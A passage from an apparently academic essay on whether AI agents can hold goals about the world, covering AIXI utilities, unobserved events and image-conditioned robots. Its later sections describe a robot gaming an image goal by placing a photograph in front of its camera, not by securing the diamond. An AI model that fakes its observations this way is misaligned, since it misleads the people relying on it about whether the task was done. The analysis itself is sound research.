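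*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) shows how to replace AIXI's reward with a utility function over such histories. It proves that a best policy exists if the utility function is continuous, which roughly means that events in the very distant future make almost no difference. Without this condition, there may be no best policy. For example, an agent that gets utility 1 − 1/*t* for first pressing a button at step *t* always does better by waiting one more step. A score that depends only on the first thousand steps is always continuous, so the diamond score is continuous if attempts have a fixed length.

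The change makes AIXI's goals much more varied, but it doesn't give AIXI direct access to the world. *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI* objects that AIXI optimises its input and not parts of the world it cannot observe, and adds that a utility function over histories still takes only what the agent can see. To calculate P(diamond | *h*) in the formula for the diamond score, somebody has to identify diamonds in every model that AIXI considers. This is the problem that de Blanc described, and someone must solve it before a utility function over histories can express the goal.

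### Events the agent will never observe

Suppose the robot's owner will switch it off permanently at noon and wants the diamond to be in a museum tomorrow. The robot can give it to a courier, who delivers it with probability 0.8, or post it, which works with probability 0.6. Either way, the robot will never find out whether the diamond arrived.

No image from the robot's own camera can show that it has succeeded. The owner could set a picture of the diamond in the courier's hands as the goal, but then the owner would have done the planning for the robot. If the robot later learned that the courier was a thief, it would still hand over the diamond, because that is what the picture shows.

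A goal about an inferred state handles the case, since the robot's model gives the courier a 0.8 probability of success and the post 0.6. A score for histories works too, if it assigns those numbers to the two final actions and changes them when the robot learns about the thief. The robot could estimate the probabilities from earlier deliveries it could check. But it could not learn the task by trial and error from its own attempts, because it never finds out whether they succeeded. Someone would have to tell it which attempts succeeded, using a simulation or reports from other people.

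Wyeth and Hutter show that the agent's last observation also raises a question about utility. Some of AIXI's programs stop making predictions after a while, and one can treat this as either the agent's death or ignorance about what comes next. In one example, a safe action earns 1 per step. A risky action earns 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is a 50% chance that the predictions stop. Rewards are weighted by 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second, and so on.

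| Choice at every step | Value if stopping means death | Value if stopping means ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 1 | 1 |
| Risky action | 2/3 | 4/3 |

The first agent avoids the risky action because death brings no further reward. The second agent assumes the worst reward that is still possible, which in this example is 1 per step, so the risky action becomes the better choice. The two agents make the same predictions about everything they might observe and disagree only about how to value outcomes they may never observe.

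Things that never affect any observation, even indirectly, are a harder case. Hibbard's agent looks for a short program that explains its experience, and a variable with no effect on that experience only makes the program longer. The agent would probably leave it out, and a goal about it would then have nothing to refer to. The diamond in the museum does not have this problem, because a rule that diamonds continue to exist when nobody is looking is shorter than one that makes an exception for each diamond the robot loses sight of. A person offered a fortune to change a variable with no connection to anything observable would not know how to begin, so by Yudkowsky's test such variables are not counterexamples.

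People are also direct evidence that intelligent agents can have goals about events they will never observe. Someone who buys life insurance may care a great deal about their family's income after they die. By Armstrong's argument from the variety of human goals, this supports the thesis for agents of roughly human intelligence, though Christiano's worry is about systems far more powerful than people.

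### Pictures as goals in trained agents

Park and colleagues describe a target by its distance from every other state, which addresses a related problem with image goals. They proved that the exact distances contain enough information for an agent to reach the target as quickly as possible, and that two pictures of the same underlying state get the same description. A picture of the display case in the morning and another in the evening would therefore give the robot the same goal, even though the light has changed.

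The second proof assumes that every observation comes from exactly one underlying state. One state can still produce many pictures, but two states can't look the same, so the proof doesn't cover the case where a photograph looks the same to the robot as the secured diamond. Suppose the robot needs three steps to put up the photograph and ten to secure the diamond. If it measures its distance to the picture, it will get three steps and put up the photograph. Measuring distance helps the robot ignore irrelevant differences between images, but it can't distinguish states that produce the same image.

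Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, tested how much an accurate description of the target helps. In simulated mazes, they replaced the learned distances with exact ones and kept the rest of the training the same. Six of nine comparisons showed no clear difference, two favoured the exact distances and one favoured the learned ones. In a large maze, they then distorted the distances to the farthest targets so badly that their order was partly reversed. Success fell by only about five or six percentage points, which could have been chance. But when they gave the agent a more detailed encoding of its own position, one algorithm's success rate rose from 32% to 84%.

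These agents received their positions directly, so the results may not apply to agents that see only images. But they show that an agent can reach many targets even with an inaccurate description of how far away they are, so a good success rate is limited evidence of how accurately an agent represents its goal.

Robots that plan with world models face the photograph problem more directly. A world model predicts what the camera will show after each possible action, and the robot can search for actions whose predicted images match the target. If the model is poor, the robot may never discover that a photograph would work. A better model would correctly predict a 95% chance that the photograph produces the target image, and the robot would use it. Better prediction can therefore make an agent with an image goal less useful to someone who wants the diamond. The designer can prevent this by having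 the robot compare predicted states instead of images, as long as those states include whether something is blocking the camera.

A recent robot from Ma and colleagues is given goals as pictures of how objects should end up. When it moves an object to the right place, its camera image also matches the target, so its successes are compatible with either a goal about the world or a goal about its own observations. Only a test in which the robot could fake the image would distinguish the two.

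### The part of the argument that survives

Image-conditioned robots still support the claim that one trained policy can competently pursue many different goals. Without further assumptions, they support it only for goals that are target images. Extending the claim to goals about objects requires that the image reliably show where the objects are and that the agent have no easier way to produce the image than moving the objects.

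Experiments in simulators provide better evidence about goals in the world. Vélez García and colleagues gave their network a target position for a cube, and both the network's input and the test of success used the cube's actual position. This avoids the camera problem, but only because the agent has perfect sensors. The reactor experiment doesn't give the agent perfect sensors, but it has only one kind of goal.

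No experiment described here combines the two in one set of weights that can take many different goals about hidden states. For events an agent will never observe, support for the thesis has to come from constructions like Hibbard's and from the example of human beings. These show that intelligence of roughly the human level is compatible with such goals, but they leave open Christiano's question about more powerful systems.
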